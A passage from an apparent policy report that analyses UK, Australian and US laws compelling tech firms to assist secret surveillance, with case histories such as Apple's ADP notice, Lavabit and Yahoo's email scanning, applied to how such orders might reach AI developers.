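3. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, approves the decision. The commissioner asks whether it was lawful and reasonable, which is easier to satisfy than asking whether the judge would have made the same choice.

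If the commissioner refuses, the Home Secretary can ask the head of the commissioners to decide instead. Ministers can impose on a company only the kinds of obligation listed in published regulations. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2017* were an early draft of those regulations.

Under section 255, neither the company nor its staff may disclose the notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission. This duty applies automatically to every notice, unlike the gag on a national security letter. Section 255 doesn't appear to make disclosure a crime in itself.

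A company that objects to a notice can ask the Home Secretary to review it. The Home Secretary must then consult a Judicial Commissioner about proportionality and a technical board about feasibility and cost. After that, the company can take its case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

Parliament strengthened the government's position in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024. While a review is under way, a company may no longer make changes that would reduce the help it can already give. Ministers can also order a company to warn them before it makes such a change to a service. The warning gives them time to prepare a capability notice, but no power to veto the change. A company planning a change like the one that ended Google's location warrants in the United States might have to tell the British government first. The same could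 apply to an AI developer that wanted to encrypt its users' conversations or delete them quickly.

### The order to Apple

Apple offers a setting called Advanced Data Protection (ADP), which stores the encryption keys to most of a user's iCloud data on the user's devices. Apple can't read that data, so it can't give investigators a readable copy, even if they have a warrant.

On February 7, 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple in January with a notice demanding a blanket capability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users outside Britain. A later court filing described the order's reach as worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Later in February, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection (ADP) in Britain. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government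 served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks this amounted to compliance in practice. Withdrawing ADP in Britain would not have given the government access to protected accounts in other countries.

Apple challenged the notice at the tribunal. The Home Office asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret by not listing the hearing publicly. The judges said it would be "a truly extraordinary step" to hold a hearing that the public did not know about, and published a listing without the parties' names. After the hearing, in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the tribunal disclosed who was suing whom and which power the case concerned. It neither confirmed nor denied that Apple had received a notice.

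Meanwhile, the American government was pressing Britain to back down. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress that she shared their "grave concern". President Trump told *The Spectator* that the demand was something "you hear about with China". In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders* cites the newspaper's reporting that the new order covers only British users.

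The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim that October, according to Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own case. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. The Home Office still refused to say whether there was a notice, arguing that confirming one would harm national security.

On November 19, 2026, the tribunal rejected that argument and confirmed that the notice existed. Keenan and Basri say that no British court had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order in public against the government's wishes.

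British judges usually accept the government's view of a national security risk unless it is irrational, so the result depended on how the government had behaved. The Home Office said that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" any notice, and that an investigation had found no government source for the press reports. The Home Office gave no details of the investigation, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). The judges inferred from the press reports that the government had authorized officials to brief reporters. The tribunal found that anyone with even a passing interest already knew about the notice, as Crane (2026) summarizes the ruling for the barristers' chambers 11KBW.

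The government lost only in part. The tribunal agreed that publishing the notice's full contents would damage national security, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). It has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027, partly in secret. Apple wants the tribunal to decide whether the act lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers. As of late November, new users in Britain still could not turn on ADP. Apple says existing users will have to turn it off, but it had not set a deadline.

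### How the order became known

Apple did not announce the order. The *Washington Post* identified two of its sources only as a former White House security adviser and a consultant who advised the United States on encryption. The leak therefore seems to have come from people with American connections, who had reason to object because the order covered American users. Gabbard, who oversaw the American intelligence agencies, said she had not known about the matter until the press reported it.

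Apple then withdrew ADP, which gave the story some support that anyone could check. British users could see that the setting was gone, but not why. If Apple had left the setting in place and secretly kept a copy of the keys, users would have seen no change.

British officials also disclosed information when it suited them. *The Times* attributed its confirmation to Home Office sources. Before the September 2026 hearing, two members of the US Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General and Vice President but had barred it from discussing the issue further with Congress (quoted in Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). The government can choose who takes part in the argument by waiving the secrecy duty for only some people.

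The rest came through litigation, but that required a company willing to sue twice and a government willing to continue the case. Martin points out that the government can withdraw or settle a case rather than confirm something it wants to hide.

The Apple case shows that a British notice can leak within weeks, but it is weaker evidence that an order to an AI developer would leak. The Apple order affected people worldwide, angered a powerful ally and led the company to remove a feature. An order to copy one user's chatbot conversations would do none of those things. An order to retrain a model would involve more staff and affect more users, so it would be more likely to leak, though the product might look the same.

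### Whether British law reaches AI developers

The 2016 act defines "telecommunications operator" to include much more than phone companies. The term also covers providers of services that help people create, manage or store communications sent over a network. A communication can be a signal between "a person and a thing", which fits a prompt to a chatbot fairly well. An AI developer with British users would therefore struggle to argue that it falls outside the act, though no published ruling has tested this.

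A notice could only require the developer to build a capability that helps it carry out warrants or data demands under the act. A live feed of a suspect's conversations would easily qualify. Keeping conversations readable would probably qualify too, and an order to do so would closely resemble the order to Apple.

Retraining is harder to fit under a capability notice. If an assistant ran entirely on a suspect's phone, officials might say that an altered copy would help them carry out a warrant for equipment interference, the term for hacking in the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. The developer would reply that the regulations do not list retraining. A developer based abroad would have another argument, because the act as Parliament passed it lets ministers go to court against a foreign company over notices that concern interception or communications data, but not hacking. A capability notice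 could not lawfully require a developer to make a model favour a political party, since no warrant under the act would authorize that.

Section 252 of the act gives the Home Secretary a looser power that has received much less attention. With a national security notice, the minister can make an operator in the United Kingdom take any steps the minister considers necessary for national security, including providing services that help an intelligence agency work more effectively. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice, and the same secrecy duty applies. Under the act's *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, anything the notice requires counts as "lawful for all purposes".

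Ministers can't use a national security notice mainly to do something that needs a warrant, but supplying an agency with an unrestricted or retrained model does not obviously need one. If officials wanted such a model from a developer with operations in Britain, like Google DeepMind, a national security notice would suit them better than a capability notice. The developer could still argue that the demand was disproportionate and that a law about telecommunications was never meant to cover the supply of AI models.

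### Australia's three steps

Australia's Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act, passed in December 2018, gives agencies three ways to seek help.

| Step | Who issues it | Must the company comply? | What it can seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | The head of a police or intelligence agency | No | Existing help or a new capability |
| Technical assistance notice | The head of a police agency or of ASIO, the domestic security service | Yes | Help the company can already give |
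| Technical capability notice | The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | Yes | A new capability |

Agencies have mostly used voluntary requests. Under the law as passed, a company that defied either kind of notice risked a fine of about A$10 million.

A compulsory notice must be reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. No judge has to approve it, although it can't replace a warrant where another law requires one. Before issuing a capability notice, the Attorney-General must normally consult the company for at least 28 days. The company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former senior judge. The Attorney-General has to consider their report but doesn't have to follow it.

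Anyone at the company who reveals a request or notice without authority can go to prison for up to five years. The law makes exceptions for getting legal advice, complying with the order and dealing with official inspectors. An engineer who suspected misuse could therefore report it to an inspector, but would risk prison for telling a reporter. A company may also publish how many requests and notices it received over a period of at least six months.

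The help that agencies can seek under the law includes concealment, so a company may have to hide the fact that an agency has done something covertly. That help does not include making false or misleading statements. A developer could rely on that limit if officials wanted it to train an assistant to deny reporting on its user.

This law almost certainly covers AI developers, because it applies to anyone who provides an electronic service with "one or more end-users in Australia" or develops software for such a service.

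### Would the systemic-weakness ban protect a model?

None of the three steps may require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, or stop it from repairing one. The law defines this as a weakness that affects "a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness that the company introduces selectively into devices or services connected with a particular person, if this doesn't put other people's information at risk.

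This ban covers only electronic protection, which the law describes by examples such as encryption and passwords. It therefore doesn't rule out every change to a model, even one that reaches all users. A model's honesty and political balance are not forms of electronic protection. Most of its trained refusals aren't either, though a developer could argue that refusals to reveal private data are.

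The government could also dispute whether one company's model is "a whole class of technology", because the law does not define how big a class must be. If the class is all chatbots, a change to Claude alone might fall outside the ban, but if it is everyone who uses the same model, the ban would apply to any change that weakened security.

| Ordered change | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| The model favours one party in its answers | Probably not, because no electronic protection is weakened |
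| The model reports all users who discuss a subject | Unclear, since this harms privacy without necessarily breaking encryption or passwords |
| The model writes code with faulty encryption for all customers | Probably, if the model counts as a class of technology |
| A separate copy reports on one suspect | Probably not, unless it endangers other people's information |

Other parts of the law would stop some of these orders. A capability notice can't require a company to build a way to remove electronic protection, or to build a new interception capability for a telecommunications service. The help must also relate to an agency's lawful functions, such as enforcing serious criminal law or protecting national security, which should rule out political bias. The developer would have to make these arguments to officials or a court without its users knowing about the order.

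## What official counts and inspections show

Evidence of how often governments use these powers, and how often officials break the rules, comes from totals that agencies and companies publish and from inspectors who have read the secret files. Nearly all of it is American, because China publishes nothing comparable.

### The American totals for 2025

The fullest official count is ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published in April.

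| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 targets | 291,824 | 349,823 | A foreign person or group abroad whose account the agencies follow |
| FISA orders that require probable cause | 342 | 278 | One court decision on an application, including renewals |
| Targets of those orders | 602 | 606 | A person or group, however many orders name them |
| NSLs | 10,854 | 8,865 | One letter, however many accounts it lists |
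| Requests within those NSLs | 37,267 | 29,203 | One item in a letter, such as an email address |
| FBI searches of Section 702 material for Americans' data | 5,518 | 7,413 | One search term, however often agents used it |

The number of Section 702 targets rose by a fifth in a year, but a target is not always one person. It can be a whole organization, and ODNI counts two accounts as two targets until it learns that one person uses both. The FBI's figure is not a count of Americans, because if agents run a batch of 50 searches and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. The figure also covers only the FBI's own share of the material, which comes from about 3% of the targets.

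None of these figures is a count of companies or kinds of help. ODNI explains that the FISA Court sometimes directs a provider to give technical assistance, but ODNI excludes those orders and counts only decisions on the government's applications. It also gives no figure for the directives that officials send to providers under Section 702. The United States therefore publishes no count of compelled assistance. If the court ever approved an order to retrain a model, that order might add one to the total of 278 or might not be counted.

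It is also hard to tell from the number of orders how many people they affect. In 2025 the court issued three orders for business records under FISA, down from eight the year before. The three orders brought in 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, over four times as many as in 2024, because ODNI counts everyone in contact with a target. The public can see this only because Congress requires a separate count of identifiers, but no law requires a count of the users affected by a change to a product.

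A 2025 case suggests what the public might learn if officials asked the court for something new. In January, the court considered an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique that raised novel or significant legal questions. It refused because the FBI had not shown probable cause for each account or place it wanted to watch. ODNI released the opinion in July, so the public learned of the application within six months, but the technique is still secret.

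### Mistakes that nobody noticed

Public totals are supposed to deter abuse because outsiders can check them. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (Bellon, Haller and colleagues, 2024) tested whether outsiders do check them, using the government's figures, reports from 41 companies, and the letters that companies published after a gag ended.

The Justice Department and ODNI both publish yearly totals of NSL requests, but their totals for 2019 and 2021 disagreed. The department had swapped two digits in one of its 2019 figures, writing 19,601 instead of 19,061. ODNI made a bigger mistake, reporting 39,214 requests for 2021 when the correct number was 31,825. The researchers found no sign that anyone had publicly noticed either error before they reported them.

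ODNI officials told the researchers that the system for tracking NSLs was not set up for counting and that they were short of resources. The 2021 error overstated the FBI's activity rather than concealing any, but if 7,389 nonexistent requests could go unnoticed, a single unusual order could too.

The researchers also found that the file numbers on published letters sometimes rose faster than the official count of letters. The FBI may have numbered letters that it never sent, but ODNI did not comment. Too few letters are public to show whether it did, because companies have published only 0.3% of those issued from 2015 to 2020.

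### What AI developers may publish

Companies could fill the gap by disclosing the demands they receive, but a company under a gag can publish the number only in broad ranges. Section 1874 of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows ranges of 1,000, 500, 250 or 100. A company can report NSLs separately from FISA orders only if it uses ranges of 1,000 or 500. If it uses the narrower ranges, it must combine them into one total, and figures in ranges of 100 must also be delayed by one year.

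Twitter, now X, wanted to publish the exact number of demands it had received, including "zero" for any kind it had not received. It sued the Justice Department in 2014 and lost in 2020, according to Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. The Ninth Circuit upheld that result in March 2023, after reading classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see. The judges accepted that exact numbers could help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was watching. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

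The court's argument is strongest for a small or new service. If a young AI developer's count went from zero to one, a foreign spy who used its chatbot would have good reason to stop. The argument is weaker for a company with hundreds of millions of users, because the spy could learn almost nothing from a count of 12. Automattic, which supported Twitter in court, complains that the ranges reduce users' trust in companies that have nothing to hide.

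OpenAI reports in ranges of 250. In the second half of 2025, it received between 0 and 249 national security demands, which affected between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic reports in ranges of 100, and for 2024 it reported 0 to 99 demands aimed at 0 to 99 accounts. Because of the delay, Anthropic's figure for 2026 can't appear before 2028.

Both companies can report ordinary requests from police and other agencies more precisely. Anthropic reported zero for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 22 requests and provided data in response to nine. OpenAI reported 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the previous half-year.

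Google and Microsoft publish company-wide figures, which would not distinguish a demand about one of their AI models from those about email and cloud storage. For years, Google has reported fewer than 500 FISA demands for content every six months, which together covered tens of thousands of accounts.

Suppose a developer reports in ranges of 250. Very different events could produce the same entry:

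| What happened in the half-year | Demands reported | Accounts reported |
|---|---|---|
| The developer received nothing | 0–249 | 0–249 |
| The FBI sent 200 NSLs, each asking for one user's name | 0–249 | 0–249 |
| Officials used one directive to follow 10,000 users | 0–249 | 10,000–10,249 |
| One order required a retrained model for use against one suspect | 0–249 | 0–249 |

The range for accounts is more useful than the range for demands because it would reveal large-scale live monitoring. The reported ranges suggest that this was not happening at OpenAI in late 2025 or at Anthropic in 2024, at least under orders addressed to those companies. Officials could have gone to a cloud host instead. The last row is the most worrying because a retrained model could reach millions of people while the developer truthfully reported a single targeted account.

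A company that has never received a demand is not under a gag order, so it can say that it has received none. Thirteen of the 41 companies that Bellon and colleagues studied said they had never received an NSL. A developer that reports "0 to 249" may also have received nothing, because a cautious lawyer might recommend the range in either case, so that the company doesn't reveal its first order by changing its wording.

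### Powers that the American ranges leave out

The ranges cover only NSLs and FISA. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for a model under the Defense Production Act, the order would not appear in them, and the developer would not have to announce it.

Government reporting on the act doesn't help much either. The House bill would require a full list of Title I actions, which suggests that Congress doesn't currently get one. Even a complete total would obscure a lot, because the Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year, and most of them are for ordinary military supplies.

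Australia's figures are better in one respect, because they count each of the law's three steps separately. In the law's first few years, police agencies made no more than a few dozen voluntary requests a year and reported no technical capability notices. An order requiring an AI developer to build a new capability for the police would therefore stand out. The public count excludes the intelligence agencies' use of the law.

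### What inspectors found in the secret files

Inspections can reveal what official totals leave out. The Justice Department's inspector general, who investigates the department, including the FBI, began examining national security letters after Congress ordered a review in 2006. His first report, in March 2007, covered 77 case files from four FBI field offices, with 293 letters from 2003 to 2005. In 17 of the files, he found possible violations that the FBI had not reported. He also found 17% more letters in the files than in the database the FBI used for its reports to Congress, so the official counts had been too low.

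The same review found that FBI staff had used "exigent letters" to get telephone records without any legal order. In the letters, they claimed there was an emergency and typically promised that a subpoena would follow, but often there was no emergency and nobody had asked for a subpoena. In the full report, published in January 2010, the inspector general counted 722 of these letters from 2003 to 2006. Employees of three phone companies worked inside the FBI unit involved, and agents sometimes requested records by email or on Post-it notes. The FBI also improperly obtained reporters' phone records.

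No one compelled the phone companies to help, so no count of NSLs or court orders included what they gave. The inspector general discovered the practice about four years after it began, and only because Congress had sent him to look at something else. An AI developer whose engineers work beside intelligence officers could also start helping without being compelled.

In October 2014, the department reissued its 2007 and 2008 reports on NSLs with more of the text declassified, but passages on a couple of dozen pages were still secret, according to an article that Dissent (2014) reposted in *Two Reports About FBI’s Use of National Security Letters Reissued*. Bellon and colleagues point out that the inspector general isn't expected to publish more reports on NSLs unless Congress orders them. The most recent one they list dates from 2014, eight years before ChatGPT's release.

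FISA applications have also contained errors. In December 2019 the inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The first application had been made roughly three years earlier. The FISA Court had approved all four because its judges relied on what the FBI told them, and Page had no lawyer there to correct it.

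The inspector general sampled 29 other applications from 2014 to 2019 to find out whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them, and he found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25. The Justice Department later told the court that only a few of the errors were material, which is less reassuring about the four applications with missing files than about the rest.

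The court has also criticized how the FBI searches the communications it already holds. In an April 2022 ruling, it described an agent who had searched Section 702 material for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers caught the error and concluded that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to be permissible. The government released the ruling in May 2023.

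### Whether layered review works

Officials argue that this is how the system should work, with an agency checking itself, the Justice Department checking the agency, the court checking both, and Congress able to change the law. Congress changed the law in 2024, and the Justice Department must now audit each FBI search for an American's data within 180 days.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Its staff based the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) on briefings, correspondence and classified material from the agencies. They report that 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans between April and November 2024 followed the rules, a figure the Justice Department made public in a March 2025 report. At that rate, about 110 of the 7,413 searches in 2025 would have been improper.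 The staff also report that, from 2021 to 2024, compliance with the rules on choosing targets was at least 99.82% at the National Security Agency and at least 99.96% at the FBI.

The inspector general similarly wrote in October 2025 that the FBI no longer seemed to be "engaging in the widespread noncompliant querying" of a few years earlier. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the National Security Agency's top lawyer, told CyberScoop that the 2024 reforms had "a dramatic effect" (*The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*, 2026). The official count of the FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025.

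Critics reply that the official count depends on what the FBI chooses to log. One FBI system had a filter that let agents pick a participant from a list and read that person's communications with a target, but the FBI did not record these as searches. Justice Department lawyers became concerned about the filter in August 2024, and the inspector general's 2025 report made the problem public. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told CyberScoop that using the filter clearly met the legal definition of a search. In 2026 the FISA Court reportedly agreed that agencies must count such searches when they concern Americans, and the administration planned to appeal.

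PCLOB's staff think the filter probably did little harm to privacy, since agents were mostly narrowing results they had already obtained through a permitted search. Gerstell agrees but admits that nobody has the data to be sure. They may be right, but the filter is still a serious problem for the argument from layered review, because every later check starts from the FBI's log and will miss any search that isn't in it.

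Searches probably did fall, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain, and the reforms are part of the reason. The government also told the staff that paperwork, audit fatigue and agents' fear of being punished for a mistake contributed. The staff believe agents may now be avoiding searches they should run.

Both sides can cite this history, because reviewers did catch the false emergencies, the faulty applications and the searches for campaign donors, but usually years later. Late detection can be good enough for surveillance abuses that leave records and continue for long periods, but it would be much less useful against a model that officials retrained shortly before an election. All these inspections also concerned people's records and communications. To detect a changed model, an inspector would have to know that the order existed and have the technical skill to examine the weights.

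Critics also worry about who does the audits. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that they amount to the executive branch policing itself. Inspectors general are more independent than the FBI's own lawyers, but the president can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's, who would have been well placed to examine a model on a military network.

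### An oversight board with one member

PCLOB is supposed to provide a more independent check. It has five seats and needs a quorum of three to make formal decisions. The board voted in December 2024 to begin its latest review of Section 702. The next month, President Trump removed its three Democratic members. When the report came out on April 2, 2026, the board listed only one member, Beth Williams. The staff published the report without a board vote, under a policy for periods without a quorum.

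The staff still had access to classified material and gave a longer, secret version to the White House, the agencies and Congress. But on the point that matters most to AI companies, the public summary mainly repeats the government's assurance to the staff that it had applied the 2024 definition of a provider only in the limited way the Justice Department had promised Congress.

The board can obtain records from federal agencies and interview their employees, but it can't order an agency to stop an activity. To compel a company to testify, it has to ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena. It would therefore need help from the Justice Department, which approves much of the surveillance, to question an unwilling AI developer. Its remit is also limited to government efforts to protect the country from terrorism, so it might have no authority to investigate a model that officials had altered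 for another purpose.

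## What secret orders looked like once they became public

No secret order to change an AI model is publicly known. The closest evidence comes from email and internet companies that received secret orders which later became public. Five American cases are documented well enough to compare. They range from a request for one customer's records to a program that searched the incoming email of hundreds of millions of people.

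### Nicholas Merrill's eleven-year gag

In 2004 the FBI hand-delivered a national security letter to Nicholas Merrill, who ran Calyx, a small web-hosting firm in New York, according to PBS Frontline's *Gag Order Gone, Secrets of a National Security Letter are Revealed* (2015). The FBI wanted records about one customer and forbade Merrill to tell anyone. Represented by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, he sued that April as "John Doe" and was the first person to challenge such a letter in court, according to the ACLU's *National Security Letter Recipient Can Speak Out For First Time*.

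The courts published rulings while Merrill was still anonymous, so people could read about the dispute without knowing which company had received the letter or what the FBI had asked for. In 2010 the FBI let him identify himself. In a statement published by the NYCLU, the ACLU's New York affiliate, he said he had spent six years unable to tell even his family about the letter.

The contents of the letter stayed secret for another five years. On August 28, 2015, Judge Victor Marrero ruled that the FBI could no longer justify what remained of the gag, according to Just Security's *Lifting the Gag Order on One NSL is Good*. The Intercept (2015) reported that by then the FBI's investigation was long over and most details of the letter were already public. The government did not appeal within the 90 days it had to do so. The ruling was the first since 2001 to fully lift an NSL gag.

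On November 30, Merrill published the list of records the FBI wanted. According to Fortune (2015), the list included a "radius log", which contained location data from cell towers. Section 2709, the NSL statute, doesn't mention location data. The public had to wait eleven years to see how broadly the FBI had interpreted its power. Merrill withheld the customer's identity for privacy reasons.

### Yahoo's secret court case

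In 2007 the government ordered Yahoo to help it monitor foreign users abroad without a separate warrant for each. It relied on the Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702, and wanted the full text of emails as well as records about them. Yahoo refused, and in November the government asked the FISA Court to compel it.

Few people at Yahoo seem to have known about the case. Filings that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence later released include statements from a company lawyer and a compliance manager in the legal department. Another in-house lawyer, Elizabeth Banker, ran the case with an outside firm, which described it in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014).

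The court ruled against Yahoo on April 25, 2008. Yahoo's lawyers couldn't read the decision until four days later, and they couldn't take notes. They received a copy on May 5, and the government demanded that Yahoo say the same day whether it would comply. Yahoo appealed instead and asked to postpone compliance. The government then asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate, four weeks of refusal would have cost Yahoo about $26 million, and the next four another $420 million. The court refused to postpone compliance, so Yahoo began helping while it appealed. It lost the appeal that August.

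Stewart Baker, a former top lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA), defended the government's conduct in *U.S. threatened massive fine to force Yahoo to release data* (Timberg, 2014). He said that courts often require a party to comply during an appeal, and that critics forget the lives at stake. This defends the fines better than it defends withholding evidence from Yahoo. The government had given the judges a classified file much longer than the one it shared with Yahoo. The file included an earlier FISA Court decision on the procedures Yahoo was contesting, and Yahoo's lawyers first saw that decision in August 2014. An AI developer that fought a secret order to retrain a model could also have to argue that the change was unnecessary without seeing why officials wanted it.

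Yahoo did win one point, as both courts rejected the government's argument that the company had no right to object on behalf of its users. Congress later wrote the right to challenge directives into law.

The appeals court published a redacted version of its opinion in January 2009 without naming Yahoo. Timberg reports that the ruling helped officials persuade other technology companies that the courts had already approved such demands. Yahoo couldn't say that it had resisted, and its lawyers had been warned to expect 25 years of silence. The New York Times named Yahoo in June 2013, and the government then agreed that the company's identity no longer needed to be secret. About 1,500 pages of filings became public in September 2014, and papers from the lower court became public in May 2016, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section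 105B*.

### PRISM

The New York Times named Yahoo a week after a much larger disclosure. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given journalists a top-secret presentation about PRISM, a programme that had been collecting data from American internet companies since 2007. According to Illinois Public Media, the presentation had 41 slides, was dated April 2013 and was meant for briefing intelligence analysts. The slides listed Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple, Yahoo, AOL, Paltalk, YouTube and Skype.

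The leak established that the programme existed but left unclear how it worked. Greenwald and MacAskill (2013), in *NSA Prism Program Taps In to User Data*, reported that the NSA had direct access to the companies' servers, which the companies denied. In *Tech Companies Concede to Surveillance Program*, a New York Times article from the same month, people briefed on the negotiations compared the arrangement to a locked mailbox, where a company left data for the government to collect after its lawyers had reviewed each request. If that account is right, the companies supplied the data but were truthful in denying direct access.

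Some of the people who issued the denials may not have known about the programme. The same article reports that employees who handled FISA requests weren't allowed to discuss the details even with colleagues. The Washington Post, as emptywheel quotes it, reported that "only a few people at most" in each company could legally know about PRISM. A spokesperson for an AI developer could likewise deny a secret arrangement without knowing that it exists.

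James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, responded to the reports without naming the companies, according to MPR News' *Denials in surveillance program require decoding* (2013). Several companies asked the FISA Court to let them publish more about the demands they received. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, LinkedIn and Facebook dropped the case in exchange for looser reporting rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tech Giants' NSA Deal Leaves Start-Ups in the Shadows*.

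### Lavabit

Lavabit was a secure email service with about 400,000 customers. In the summer of 2013 the government wanted information about one of them, presumably Snowden, according to Just Security. A warrant from an ordinary federal court required Lavabit to hand over whatever was needed to decrypt that customer's messages, including its encryption keys, which also protected every other customer's traffic.

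Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, asked the court to cancel the demand and make the case public. On August 1 the judge refused both requests and gave him a day to hand over the keys. Levison delivered them as an illegible 11-page printout in 4-point type. The judge then imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day, and on August 7 Levison provided a disk with the keys and closed the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. By then the FBI had lost six weeks of data on its target, Just Security reports.

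Customers could see that the service had shut down, but the court papers explaining why were sealed. The details were public by April 2014, when a federal appeals court published an opinion upholding the penalties. The court reasoned that Levison hadn't raised his main arguments in the lower court, so it didn't decide whether the government can force an email provider to surrender its keys, as EFF notes.

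A leading AI developer would be much less likely than Lavabit to shut down over one order. It might withdraw a single product, as Apple did in Britain, but only if the order allowed that. Lavabit's keys would have let the government read messages without further help, so the best comparison in AI is an order to hand over a model's weights, not an order to retrain it.

### The program that Yahoo's security team found

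Yahoo's email scanning is the closest of the five cases to an order to change a product secretly. *Yahoo Secretly Scanned Customer Emails for U.S. Intelligence* (Menn, 2016) broke the story for Reuters on October 4, 2016, relying on three former employees and a fourth person who knew of the events. In 2015 Yahoo had built software to search all its customers' incoming email for a particular string of characters. The software stored copies of matching messages for officials to retrieve remotely.

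The classified demand went to Yahoo's legal team. Chief executive Marissa Mayer and other executives decided to comply, partly because they expected to lose in court. That expectation was reasonable after the company's defeat in 2008, although some employees thought Yahoo could have won this time. Mayer and general counsel Ron Bell asked the email engineers to write the program and didn't tell the security team.

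The security team found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and thought that hackers had broken in. A former employee told The Intercept that it looked like a rootkit, software that gives an outsider hidden control of a computer (*Ex-Yahoo Employee*, 2016). The team opened a ticket in its internal tracking system, as it would for any serious flaw. Normally the email engineers would have had to fix the problem within 24 to 48 hours or explain why they didn't need to. But the ticket disappeared, and the former employee assumed it had been deleted.

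Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer, resigned when he learned that Mayer had approved the program. According to Menn's sources, Stamos told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. When he publicly announced in June that he was joining Facebook, he didn't mention any of this.

#### Conflicting accounts of how it worked

The day after Menn's story, The New York Times' *Yahoo Said to Have Aided U.S. Email Surveillance by Adapting Spam Filter* (2016) gave a milder version, based largely on an anonymous government official. In this account, Yahoo had only adapted its existing system for scanning incoming mail for spam, malware and child abuse images. The burden on the company was much lighter than the one the FBI had tried to put on Apple in the San Bernardino case.

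Former employees disputed this in Reuters' *U.S. Pressed to Disclose Secret Court's Order on Yahoo Email Search* (2016). They said the filters for abuse images couldn't search text, and that many employees could see the spam filters and knew how they worked. The program was instead a module attached to the Linux kernel, the core of the servers' operating system, far below the software that sorted mail. That made it hard to find and understand.

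Both sides had reasons to shape their accounts. *More Thoughts on the Yahoo Scan* (emptywheel, 2016) suggests that former security staff wanted people to know managers had overruled them, because they risked being blamed for a huge data breach Yahoo had just disclosed. Officials wanted the surveillance to sound routine. The former staff's account is more convincing on the technical point, because a small change to a familiar filter wouldn't have looked like a break-in. Even so, Yahoo may have used the old filters for part of the work.

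#### Conflicting accounts of the law behind it

A second Reuters report, citing government sources, said the scanning took place under Section 702, but Reuters later corrected it. The New York Times reported that a FISA Court judge had issued an individual order. Investigators knew that members of a foreign terrorist organization were using Yahoo but didn't know which accounts were theirs. They knew the group's messages contained a digital "signature," and they persuaded the judge that there was probable cause to believe only a foreign power used it.

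Legal experts told Reuters that the court might have stretched the idea of a specific account or place to cover Yahoo's whole network. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy & Technology said he couldn't see how that would be consistent with the Fourth Amendment. Others defended the order because courts had already allowed the government to search by content through traffic on phone companies' networks.

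The dispute matters for AI developers because Congress's 2024 ban on collecting messages that merely mention a target is part of Section 702 and might not prevent a similar search under a traditional order. If the reported reasoning still holds, a judge could approve a search of every user's prompts for a string that only one group uses.

#### When the scanning stopped

Accounts of what happened after the discovery also conflict. Former employees told Reuters that security staff disabled the program and that nobody had reinstalled it before Stamos left. Other reporting indicates that the team dropped its investigation after learning that Mayer had approved the program. According to The Intercept's source, some of the team learned the truth months after the installation but could no longer change anything.

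Yahoo called Menn's article "misleading" and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems". The present tense left open whether the program had existed before. Google said it had never received such a request. Microsoft said it had never scanned email in this way but wouldn't say whether anyone had asked it to.

On October 19, Yahoo asked Clapper to declassify the order so it could respond to the reporting, according to Fortune (2016). The ACLU asked the FISA Court to release it along with more than 20 other rulings. EFF argued that a 2015 law required officials to review the order for release. The government maintained that this law didn't cover older rulings, and the order seems to have predated it by several months.

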